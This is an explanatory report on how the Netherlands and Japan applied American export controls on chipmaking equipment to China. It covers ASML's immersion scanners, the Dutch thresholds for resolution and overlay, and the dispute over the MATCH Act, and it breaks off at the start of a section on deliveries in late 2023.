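# How the Netherlands and Japan Applied American Chipmaking Equipment Controls

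## Chipmaking tools and the American controls that allies were asked to match

Chipmaking equipment prints, deposits, etches, cleans and inspects the layers of a computer chip. A few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make almost all of the advanced models, and China is among their largest customers. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced machines to China, and set a policy of refusing most applications to supply Chinese-owned factories. It then asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own toolmakers. Both introduced controls in 2023, but with different lists, without naming China, and with looser rules for machines already in Chinese factories. The MATCH Act, a bill to align the allies' rules with the American ones, reached Congress in April 2026, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*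 describes, and was still pending late that year.

### How a chip is built

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of polished silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. Machines build the circuit on it in layers, and each layer goes through roughly the same cycle. Li (2023) describes this cycle in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide for the Dutch lithography company ASML. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. A coating machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the film. A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light through a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and its optics shrink the pattern onto the resist. The light changes the resist chemically, so a developing bath washes part of it away and leaves openings. An etching machine cuts into the film through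 these openings with reactive gases or liquid chemicals. For some layers, another machine fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts.

Cleaning and inspection take place between these steps. Cleaning machines remove leftover resist and stray particles, since one speck can ruin a chip. Inspection machines search for defects and measure how closely the new pattern lines up with the one beneath, which engineers call overlay. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and all of them must line up to within nanometres.

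Nine companies matter most for export controls, and their strengths differ from step to step.

| Step | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | ASM International | Tokyo Electron |
| Resist coating and developing | – | – | Tokyo Electron, Screen |
| Lithography | – | ASML | Nikon, Canon |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | – | Tokyo Electron |
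| Cleaning | Lam Research | – | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | ASML | – |

The table lists no American supplier of lithography machines, which explains much of the diplomacy that followed. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the combined Dutch and Japanese share of the main lithography machines at more than 99 percent in 2019. American firms were the dominant or only suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection equipment, and nearly every Chinese chip factory depended on them.

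### Types of scanner

Chipmakers call the main lithography machine a scanner. Two properties largely determine how fine a line it can print, as ERT, a European business forum, explains: the wavelength of its light, and its numerical aperture, which measures how tightly the optics can focus that light. The usual formula is

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where k₁ stands for everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure.

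Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light and print the finest features. Only ASML makes them, and none has ever gone to China; the Dutch government stopped granting licences in 2019. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use longer wavelengths. The most capable are immersion scanners, which use 193-nanometre light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, raising the numerical aperture to 1.35. Dry DUV scanners send light through air, where the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. They use 193-nanometre light or, in an older version, 248-nanometre light. I-line machines are less advanced and use 365-nanometre light, a technology in widespread use by the mid-1980s.

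For an immersion scanner, the formula gives a resolution limit of 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. ASML's immersion machines are already close to this limit (the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* has a resolution of 38 nanometres), so newer models cannot print much finer lines in one exposure. A chipmaker without EUV can still go finer by building one pattern from several exposures or process steps, which is how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC reached its 7-nanometre chips. Each step has to line up with the last, so overlay becomes the machine's limiting quality.

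Export rules sort ASML's immersion scanners, sold as the TWINSCAN NXT series, by overlay. The models that recur in the rules are, in ascending order of capability, the NXT:1970i, 1980i, 2000i, 2050i and 2100i. ASML has since added a 2150i. The trade journalist Raaijmakers (2021) reported an overlay error of 3 nanometres for the NXT:1950i of 2010, 1.4 for the 2000i and 1.0 for the 2050i, while output rose from 175 wafers an hour to 275 and then 295. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* lists an overlay error of 0.9 nanometres for the 2100i.

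Those figures measure how accurately one machine aligns a layer with its own earlier work, which the industry calls dedicated chuck overlay. Aligning with a layer from a different machine is harder. The overlay in that case is 1.3 nanometres for the 2100i and about 2 for the 1980Di, a version of the 1980i that ASML (2015) announced in September of that year. Electronic Design's *ASML ships new immersion lithography platform* (2015) reported a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.2 nanometres for the 1980Di at its launch, better than the 1.4 that Raaijmakers gave for its successor. The lower figure may come from a launch demonstration and the higher one from a guaranteed specification, and a legal threshold needs to specify which kind counts.

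Scanners can also be upgraded after they are sold, so a model number may not reflect a machine's current performance. ASML offered to upgrade the 1970Ci to the performance of the 1980Di at customers' own factories, and ASML's *DUV lithography systems* advertises packages that bring any NXT machine up to the latest technology.

### The American rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the rules. Its stated reason was military: China, it argued, was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. The chipmaking part of the rules aims to halt advanced production in Chinese-owned fabs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022)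 gives the thresholds for "advanced":

- logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors, of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below;
- DRAM, the short-term memory of a computer, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, its long-term memory, with 128 layers or more.

The generation names of logic chips are labels, and no part of a 7-nanometre chip has to measure 7 nanometres.

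Four instruments serve this aim. One of them is a new entry, 3B090, on the Bureau of Industry and Security's control list. Anyone sending equipment in that entry to China needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. CSIS counted 11 types of equipment in it, all useful only for advanced chips and all without a foreign substitute. The bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial if the buyer is Chinese-owned. It decides case by case if the buyer is a factory in China whose owner is headquartered in the United States or a trusted partner country, as with the Korean and Taiwanese fabs there. The list was narrow. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) forecast only fifty extra licence applications a year from it, against 1,600 from the new controls on advanced chips and computers.

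The end-use control is much broader, covering any item under American jurisdiction if the exporter knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a fab in China that makes chips past the thresholds. No licence exception applies. CSIS illustrates the effect with SMIC, which had begun mass production of 14-nanometre chips at some sites while others made 28- and 55-nanometre chips. Under the rule, an American toolmaker could sell practically nothing to the 14-nanometre sites, but could still supply the 28-nanometre sites with general-purpose machines that are not on any list. The control depends on what the exporter knows about each building, and the bureau told exporters to check their customers and obtain statements of end use. A companion provision covers items that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment.

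The rules on "US persons" apply to people and companies instead of goods. An American citizen or firm needs a licence to ship, help ship or service even a wholly foreign machine if the work would assist advanced chip production in China. American statute lets the bureau control what US persons do in support of nuclear weapons, missiles and a few other military programmes, ordinarily only when they know their work supports such a programme. The bureau argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes that link hard to see, so it gave notice that support for advanced chipmaking needs a licence even when nobody can identify the final use. Among other things, this stopped American toolmakers' engineers from maintaining machines at the affected fabs.

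The Entity List names organisations that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities contrary to its security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming so. Exports to them need a licence, and each entry includes the Bureau of Industry and Security's policy for reviewing applications. Listed companies can still receive licensed exports. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reports that the bureau approved 113 licences for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, worth $61.4 billion, and 188 for SMIC, worth $41.9 billion, while both were on the list. The October 2022 rules added no names but tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, most of them supercomputing centres, universities, chip designers and artificial-intelligence firms. A listing applies to a specific legal entity, so subsidiaries under other names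 could avoid the restrictions. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change that November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### When American law reaches a foreign machine

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends American licensing to goods made abroad because of how they were made. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item must meet two tests. It must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product; and it must be bound for a specified country, user or purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States used the rule in August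 2020 to restrict Huawei's access to chips that any foundry, including TSMC in Taiwan, made with American tools. The October 2022 rules applied it to advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the 28 listed organisations. A version for chipmaking equipment followed in December 2024. It is very broad, because a foreign machine on the relevant list can qualify merely by containing a chip from a plant that uses American technology, as almost any modern machine does. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* says the bureau exempted countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopt controls in line with American policy.

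Under the de minimis rule, an exporter divides the value of a product's controlled American parts by the value of the whole product. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count. For China the limit is 25 percent, so a scanner worth $60 million could contain up to $15 million of such parts and stay outside American law. For a handful of embargoed countries the limit is 10 percent. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at zero for certain immersion scanners bound for fabs that make advanced logic chips, so a single controlled American part brings such a scanner under American law unless the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. The change brought ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i under American licensing. They moved to Dutch licensing in September 2024, when the Netherlands listed them, as ASML (2024) announced. Japan had already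 met the condition for exemption by listing immersion lithography equipment, for all regions, on 23 July 2023, according to a footnote in the bureau's *De minimis U.S. content*.

### Why the rules left a gap

In October 2022, the American rules covered American machines and American staff but mostly did not cover scanners from ASML or Nikon. China could therefore keep buying immersion scanners, the machines it was least able to make itself.

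The other danger was backfilling, in which foreign suppliers make the sales that American firms are no longer allowed to make. According to CSIS, Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of the product lines that American firms dominated because catching up would have cost billions of dollars in research for a small and unprofitable share of the market. With the Americans shut out of China, by its account, the same investment could win a monopoly in a large and growing market, and perhaps a base from which to challenge American firms elsewhere. CSIS judged that China would need decades to replace the lost American equipment alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. It gave no calculation for either figure, so both are best read as informed opinion. It is hard to dispute that such help would speed up the process, however, since Tokyo Electron was already selling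 its own deposition and etching machines.

The United States still imposed its controls before its allies did. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, and negotiating with allies first would have given them more time. According to CSIS, American officials also wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs that the United States refused to bear.

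### The understanding of January 2023

The three governments concluded their talks in Washington on 27 January 2023. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported the outcome, citing people familiar with the matter, who said that the governments planned no announcement and that the two allies might need months to settle the legal details. The South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden wins deal with Netherlands and Japan on China chip curbs* reported that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion scanners, and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. Silicon UK's *US Official Confirms Japan, Netherlands Joined US China Chip Sanctions* reported that an American official soon acknowledged the deal publicly, but none of the governments has published a text. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a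 better word than "deal" because details remained open.

Before either ally had issued its rules, people with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the agreement included limits on advanced lithography equipment and a promise not to backfill. CSIS inferred the rest. It placed the dividing line at immersion scanners, partly because the existing multilateral control list already covered EUV and a new agreement had to go further. It thought components were probably included and treated limits on expert advice as more speculative. It also expected both allies to copy the American practice of judging an application by who owns the fab and how advanced its production is.

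The Dutch government gave the first official confirmation of what the controls would cover in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). In it, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced national controls on very specific technologies, including the most advanced immersion DUV lithography and deposition. The letter mentions talks with "international partners" but names no target country. It supports CSIS's account of the immersion controls, though the phrase "most advanced" allowed the government to exempt older immersion models, as the first Dutch list did.

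It remains unclear whether the allies also promised to control end uses, limit servicing, or follow later American additions to the list. According to ChinaTalk, the case for the MATCH Act in Congress is that the allies have failed to live up to their commitments, but nobody outside the three governments can check this claim because the text of those commitments is unpublished. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* credits both countries with significant and often discreet steps to restrict the supply and servicing of advanced Chinese fabs, which would not appear in published regulations.

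### Main measures, 2022–2026

| Date | Country | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, in force in stages until 21 October |
| 27 January 2023 | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Unpublished understanding on chipmaking equipment |
| 8 March 2023 | Netherlands | Announcement of national controls |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Licensing of immersion lithography and other advanced equipment, for all regions |
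| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Licensing of the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, and of some deposition equipment |
| October 2023 | United States | Revised equipment controls; zero de minimis limit for certain immersion scanners |
| 6 September 2024 | Netherlands | Publication of licensing for the NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| 2 December 2024 | United States | Controls on more equipment types; FDPR for chipmaking equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List |
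| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Licensing of certain measuring and inspection equipment |
| September 2025 | United States | Entity List restrictions extended to majority- and half-owned affiliates; suspended from 10 November 2025 to 10 January 2027 |
| April 2026 | United States | Introduction of the MATCH Act in both houses of Congress |

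## Three views of the gap between American and allied controls

All sides accept that the American, Dutch and Japanese rules differ, but they disagree about how much harm the difference does and who has the right to remove it. The sponsors of the MATCH Act see the difference as a gap in a common defence, which lets China buy and maintain equipment that American firms may not supply. The Dutch and Japanese governments see their rules as national policies aimed at specific risks. ASML and some independent analysts expect wider bans to add little security and to speed up China's own toolmaking.

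### The case for closing the gap

The bill focuses on technologies that China imports because it cannot make them, above all immersion lithography, as Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* explains. Washington fears that advanced chips and tools would strengthen China's armed forces. The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reports that the bill would make it harder for Chinese companies to produce AI chips, partly by coercing allied countries into withholding more equipment.

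An American ban works only if the buyer can't get the equipment elsewhere. When a foreign supplier fills the order instead, which is known as backfilling, an American toolmaker loses the sale and the United States gains no security. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, made this complaint at a congressional hearing in June 2025, saying that other countries could not be allowed to undermine American controls by backfilling. He threatened unilateral action if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate, according to van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*.

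The bill's Senate sponsors include the Republicans James Risch and Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim, who promised in April 2026 to level the global playing field for American technology. The bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had already called for wider and better-aligned controls in October 2025, after gathering sales figures from the leading toolmakers. According to CSIS, the bill's stated goal is to close the gaps that let China acquire advanced tools from non-American suppliers and that put American producers at a disadvantage.

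Servicing raises the same problem, because the American limits on maintenance do not apply to a Dutch engineer who works for a Dutch company. Supporters of the bill therefore want to restrict maintenance as well as sales, and the bill would bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

The sponsors also believe the allies have had enough time to align their controls voluntarily. More than three years passed between the January 2023 understanding and the bill's introduction. The Dutch government published its licensing requirement for the NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners 23 months after the first American rules. The sponsors think only a deadline backed by a penalty will complete the alignment.

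The complaint about unfair costs is stronger against Japan than against the Netherlands. CSIS names the lithography companies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's primary targets, but none of them competes with an American company for scanner orders. Tokyo Electron and Screen do have American competitors, so an American restriction can shift sales to them. For scanners, the argument for the bill therefore has to be almost entirely about security.

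American toolmakers have mixed interests. They gain from a rule that restricts Tokyo Electron as tightly as it restricts them. But China is one of their largest markets, and if Congress also widens the American ban, they lose sales there that are still legal today.

### The Dutch and Japanese governments

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch minister for foreign trade and development cooperation, has become the bill's most vocal opponent in government. In written answers to parliament on 12 May, he described Dutch policy as surgical, starting from risks to national security and aiming to prevent proliferation and undesirable end uses (Sjoerdsma, 2026). He wrote that the Netherlands shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. It acts on them under the EU Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. He added that Dutch controls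 under this law are country-neutral, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban.

The drafts of the MATCH Act, as Sjoerdsma summarised them, instead call for controls on whole countries, including China, with a presumption that officials will refuse every application. If a Chinese factory orders an immersion scanner to make chips for cars, a Dutch licensing officer can approve the sale after considering what the factory produces, who owns it and whether the scanner might end up elsewhere, whereas under the American proposal the officer would start from a presumption of refusal.

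Licensing of this kind allows harmless sales, but how well it works depends on the officials' information. A scanner that prints 28-nanometre chips can also help make 7-nanometre ones through multi-patterning, and a customer's plans can change after delivery. A flat ban avoids that risk but also stops harmless sales.

Sjoerdsma's main objection, however, is to extraterritorial legislation. He wrote in May that the Netherlands opposes it because each country is responsible for its own export law. After talks in Washington in June, he added the practical argument that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In a second set of written answers on 15 June, Sjoerdsma (2026) said that consultation in multilateral export control regimes contributes to a level playing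 field for companies. The Senate sponsors also want a level playing field but no longer believe that consultation will produce one.

His language hardened in the autumn. On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands does not let others lay down the law for it and that the proposed restrictions go much too far. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) quotes these remarks in the original Dutch and reports that he called the matter one of national interest. According to *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, he also objected that the bill covers technologies that are of no use for making AI chips. The article does not identify those technologies. If he meant older immersion scanners, SMIC's 7-nanometre chips make the claim hard to defend, but it is easier to defend for equipment that only mature fabs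 use.

In the same debate, Quell reports, Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China at all. He was more cautious in his written answer in May, where he said that the effect would depend on implementing rules and possible exceptions, and that the House and Senate were still working from separate texts. The May answer is the better guide to the bill's likely reach, since he made the stronger claim during a campaign to stop the bill.

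The Dutch government is open about its economic interest. In June Sjoerdsma said that the bill affected the core of the Dutch economy and its earning capacity. He also warned in written answers that broad measures could reduce chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable. He still maintained that national security considerations are decisive in export control.

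Japan justified its own controls in similar terms. When Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the economy minister, announced them on 31 March 2023, he said that Japan had no specific country in mind and was fulfilling its responsibility as a technological nation. His statement explains why Japan's rules look as they do, but he made it three years before the MATCH Act existed, so it isn't evidence of what the Japanese government thinks of the bill.

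Other European politicians have taken up the Dutch case. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Two days later in Paris, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely unwise. In an unusual step, the Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress. Its foreign trade committee warned in the letter that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). The members also argued that Washington was endangering the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

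Šefčovič also said that European export controls are effective and that "there is no leakage". Leakage normally means that restricted goods reach a forbidden buyer, which is only part of the American complaint. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied this, NL Times reports. But the sponsors of the MATCH Act are mainly concerned with machines that European and Japanese firms sell to China lawfully, and controls could permit those sales without any leakage.

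### The charge of inconsistency over AI chips

In the November debate Sjoerdsma also accused Washington of a double standard. The United States still allows the sale of certain advanced AI chips to China, he said, while it demands tighter controls from its allies. "That doesn't add up," he told parliament, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article that cites the Dutch news agency ANP.

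The charge has substance. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI processors, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The equipment controls exist largely to keep Chinese fabs from making processors of that class. A Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales to keep China from making chips that an American company may sell there.

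But the White House and Congress have pursued different policies, and the charge applies mainly to the White House. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, Reiners (2026) credits Nvidia's Jensen Huang with persuading Trump and his cabinet to enforce the chip controls loosely. That infuriated advocates of a harder line in both parties. The same camp wants to restrict both chips and chipmaking machines, and it backs the MATCH Act, which Congress was preparing to pass along with other measures against China's use of American chips.

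One can also defend selling chips while withholding machines. A processor is obsolete within a few years, but a scanner can print new ones for much longer. Selling finished chips may also keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and take business from Chinese chip designers. But ASML can make the same argument about scanners, since a fab that buys a Dutch machine does not buy a Chinese one. Anyone who defends chip sales because they create dependence has to explain why the argument does not apply to lithography machines. One possible answer is that a country without scanners cannot make advanced chips at all, whereas a country without Nvidia's chips can still try to make its own.

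American policy on chips was tightening as Sjoerdsma spoke. By mid-November the Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese AI companies from using American chips in overseas data centres, according to Reiners, though IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) notes that exemptions remained. Smuggling has also weakened the American controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, more than the output of a typical nuclear reactor, have ended up in China. This makes it harder for Washington to present its allies as the weak point in the system, although smuggling reflects poor enforcement and does not prove a double standard.

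The charge therefore damages the administration's standing to lecture its allies much more than it damages the lawmakers'. It also does not settle whether Dutch and Japanese machines help China make advanced chips, because the machines could do so regardless of what Nvidia is allowed to sell.

### Toolmakers and sceptical analysts

The main argument ASML's executives make against the bill is that it would defeat its own purpose. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, repeated the warning in November, according to Ma.

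The reasoning is that a new toolmaker needs customers willing to install immature machines, tolerate their faults and report problems. A Chinese fab has little reason to do that as long as it can buy from ASML. A ban removes the better alternative, so the fab has to work with a domestic supplier, whose machines then improve through use. This resembles the American worry about backfilling, except that the beneficiaries are Chinese firms instead of Japanese ones.

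The argument is weaker if China would pursue self-sufficiency just as hard without a ban. Beijing's industrial policy predates the MATCH Act, and each round of controls has given Chinese chipmakers reason to distrust foreign supply, so a further ban may add little to China's effort while still denying it machines in the meantime. The two sides also have different time horizons. The sponsors care most about the AI chips China can make in the next few years, while ASML has to think about who will compete with it in the 2030s. Both could be right if a ban held China back at first and produced a stronger competitor later.

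Stockpiling is another reason to doubt that a sales ban would do much. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough ASML scanners to keep expanding for years. It concludes that servicing has become the critical lever, because the stockpiled machines still need maintenance. This strengthens the argument for the part of the bill that covers servicing.

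Reiners, who does not work for a toolmaker, doubts the method more than the aim. He argues that forcing Europe to copy American policy would probably backfire by strengthening anti-American and pro-Chinese politicians there. He adds that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that Europe benefits when Chinese AI models compete with closed American models. This disagreement is deeper than the one over "surgical" and broad controls, because technical alignment will not satisfy both sides if they want different things.

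He also warns of retaliation. When Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered as well. He thinks that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, Beijing might punish the Netherlands to deter others. Reiners still believes a deal is possible, provided European countries turn their tougher talk about China into concrete measures. He is sceptical of coercion, and his article does not address the engineering questions.

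ASML has a large financial stake in the controls, although estimates of it vary. According to NL Times, the company earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26 and 36 percent of its revenue. Chen, citing ASML's annual report, puts the Chinese share at 29.1 percent of total sales in 2025, or €9.52 billion. Techzine gives 33 percent for the same year, probably because it counts only new machines. Quell reports that ASML expects a Chinese share of about 20 percent in 2026.

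Servicing also matters to ASML. Service and upgrades brought in €8.19 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of total sales, though only part of that came from China. ASML can better afford to lose Chinese business now than when China made up more than a third of its revenue. Quell reports a record €11.7 billion of sales and €5 billion of net profit for the third quarter of 2026. ASML still has a strong motive to oppose the bill. Its forecast about Chinese competitors may be correct, but it needs support from independent evidence.

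### China's official view

The Chinese government rejects all the controls, whichever country issues them. When the Netherlands extended its licensing to older immersion scanners in September 2024, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries to preserve its "global hegemony", according to the South China Morning Post. In April 2026, Ma reports, the ministry said that the MATCH Act would seriously disrupt the international trade order and destabilise chip supply chains, and that China would take the measures necessary to protect its companies.

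China has prepared a legal basis for such measures. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June about a Chinese decree that allows Beijing to list and penalise foreign organisations that help carry out other countries' extraterritorial laws. A company such as ASML could face punishment in China for obeying the United States. But China has kept talking to the Dutch. After a meeting in Beijing on 25 November, the two countries' foreign ministers reaffirmed the importance of their dialogue on export controls.

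### The disputed questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much authority one ally should have over another's trade. Much of the rest depends on facts that evidence could settle, at least in part:

- How much narrower are the Dutch and Japanese rules than the American ones? The sponsors' case requires a substantial gap in machines that matter for advanced chips. If the differences mostly concern minor equipment, Sjoerdsma's description of Dutch policy as surgical becomes more convincing.
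- Does law or political will explain the difference? A government whose statutes do not let it control end uses or servicing cannot comply with an American deadline until its parliament acts. A government that has the powers and leaves them unused has made a choice.
- Did the allies' delay matter? The answer depends on what Chinese chipmakers bought before the controls took effect, and on whether they would have obtained it anyway.
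- What can China make with the machines that it may still buy? Sjoerdsma says that some of the equipment in the bill is useless for AI chips, while the sponsors want to deny China the means to produce them.
- How much do the machines already in China depend on foreign servicing? If Chinese engineers can keep them running, a servicing ban would cost ASML revenue and achieve little. If they cannot, it may do more than any ban on new sales.
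- Do tighter controls speed up China's own toolmaking? China is already trying to replace foreign tools, so the useful comparison is with how fast it would progress without the additional controls.
- What does American pressure achieve? The Netherlands has tightened its rules several times since 2023, as Stan (2026) notes in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. Supporters of the bill can cite that as evidence that pressure works. Sjoerdsma maintains that coercion undermines the cooperation on which controls depend.

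## Dutch licensing of ASML's immersion scanners since 2023

Dutch controls on immersion scanners took effect in September 2023 through a ministerial order, which the trade minister can change without a vote in parliament. The order has since been amended three times. The first version covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, and the 1970i and 1980i were added a year later. The published texts specify which machines need a licence, but the government discloses far less about which buyers get one.

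### The order of June 2023

Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, signed the order on 23 June 2023 and published it a week later in the Staatscourant, the official gazette. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) requires a licence from the minister to export the equipment listed in its annex from the Netherlands. Export means taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so ASML can deliver a scanner to a German fab without a licence but needs one for Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or China. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the measure as country-neutral, like Dutch export control policy in general.

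The annex also has three entries on deposition equipment, including machines that apply the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage. These entries matter mainly to ASM International, the Dutch maker of such machines. Other entries cover pellicles, the thin membranes that protect the reticle in an EUV scanner, and the equipment for making them. Software and technology for all the listed equipment also need a licence.

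According to the explanatory note, chips made with this equipment can contribute to high-grade weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction, so the government wants to check the buyer and the intended use before a machine leaves the country. The exporter applies to Dutch customs and names the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and an end-use statement.

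The minister can attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it later. Grounds for withdrawal include false information in the application, a breach of the conditions, and the demands of national foreign and security policy. Under the last ground, ASML can lose permission for a sale even if it and its customer have followed every rule.

### The resolution test

A scanner that uses light of 193 nanometres or longer needs a licence if it meets two criteria. Its resolution must be 45 nanometres or finer, and its overlay error must be no more than a stated maximum. The order calculates resolution as

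resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ maximum numerical aperture

This is the usual formula for the smallest printable feature, with k₁ fixed at 0.25, its theoretical minimum. In a real fab, k₁ depends on the resist, the reticle and the engineers' skill. If the rule used the real value, an exporter could argue that a particular customer would never print anything finer than 50 nanometres. Fixing k₁ prevents that argument, because the result then depends only on the machine's wavelength and numerical aperture.

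| Type of scanner | Calculation | Resolution | Meets the 45 nm criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, 193 nm light, numerical aperture 1.35 | 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 | about 36 nm | Yes |
| Dry, 193 nm light, numerical aperture 0.93 | 0.25 × 193 ÷ 0.93 | about 52 nm | No |
| Dry, 248 nm light, numerical aperture 0.93 | 0.25 × 248 ÷ 0.93 | about 67 nm | No |

With 193-nanometre light, a scanner needs a numerical aperture of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nanometres. A dry scanner's aperture cannot exceed 1, so it could reach about 48 nanometres at best. The criterion therefore separates immersion scanners from dry ones, although its text mentions neither. A dry scanner falls outside the order regardless of its overlay accuracy, and the formula does not include the finer patterns a fab can make with multiple exposures.

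The 2023 version also covered any scanner with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. The 2024 amendment dropped that clause, but EUV scanners still need a licence because they are on the EU's own list.

### The overlay test

The Dutch order distinguishes between ASML's modern immersion scanners by overlay, because they all have the same wavelength and numerical aperture and so can't be separated by resolution. The first version covered scanners with a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. In September 2024 the government added those with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres.

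| Model | Dedicated chuck overlay | Dutch licence required since |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | 7 September 2024 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | 1 September 2023 |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | 1 September 2023 |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1 September 2023 |

Raaijmakers and ASML published the figures for the newer models. The range for the 1970i and 1980i follows from ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), which names them as the models that the second band brought under Dutch licensing.

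The 1980Di would have needed a Dutch licence from the start if it were classified by its reported launch overlay of 1.2 nanometres. But the order refers to a machine's maximum overlay value, which suggests that the guaranteed specification counts, not the best demonstration result. The technical note defines overlay in one sentence and gives no measuring procedure, so the classification probably depends heavily on the manufacturer's specifications.

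The first threshold was just above the overlay of the 2000i, the oldest model it covered, and did not cover the 1980i. Some older immersion scanners remain outside both bands. The NXT:1950i of 2010, for example, has a reported overlay of 3 nanometres and would not need a licence under the order.

### Deliveries in late 2023 and the partial revocation

ASML had known since March 2023 that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion scanners. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), the company said it expected no material effect, a forecast based partly on how it expected the government to handle applications.

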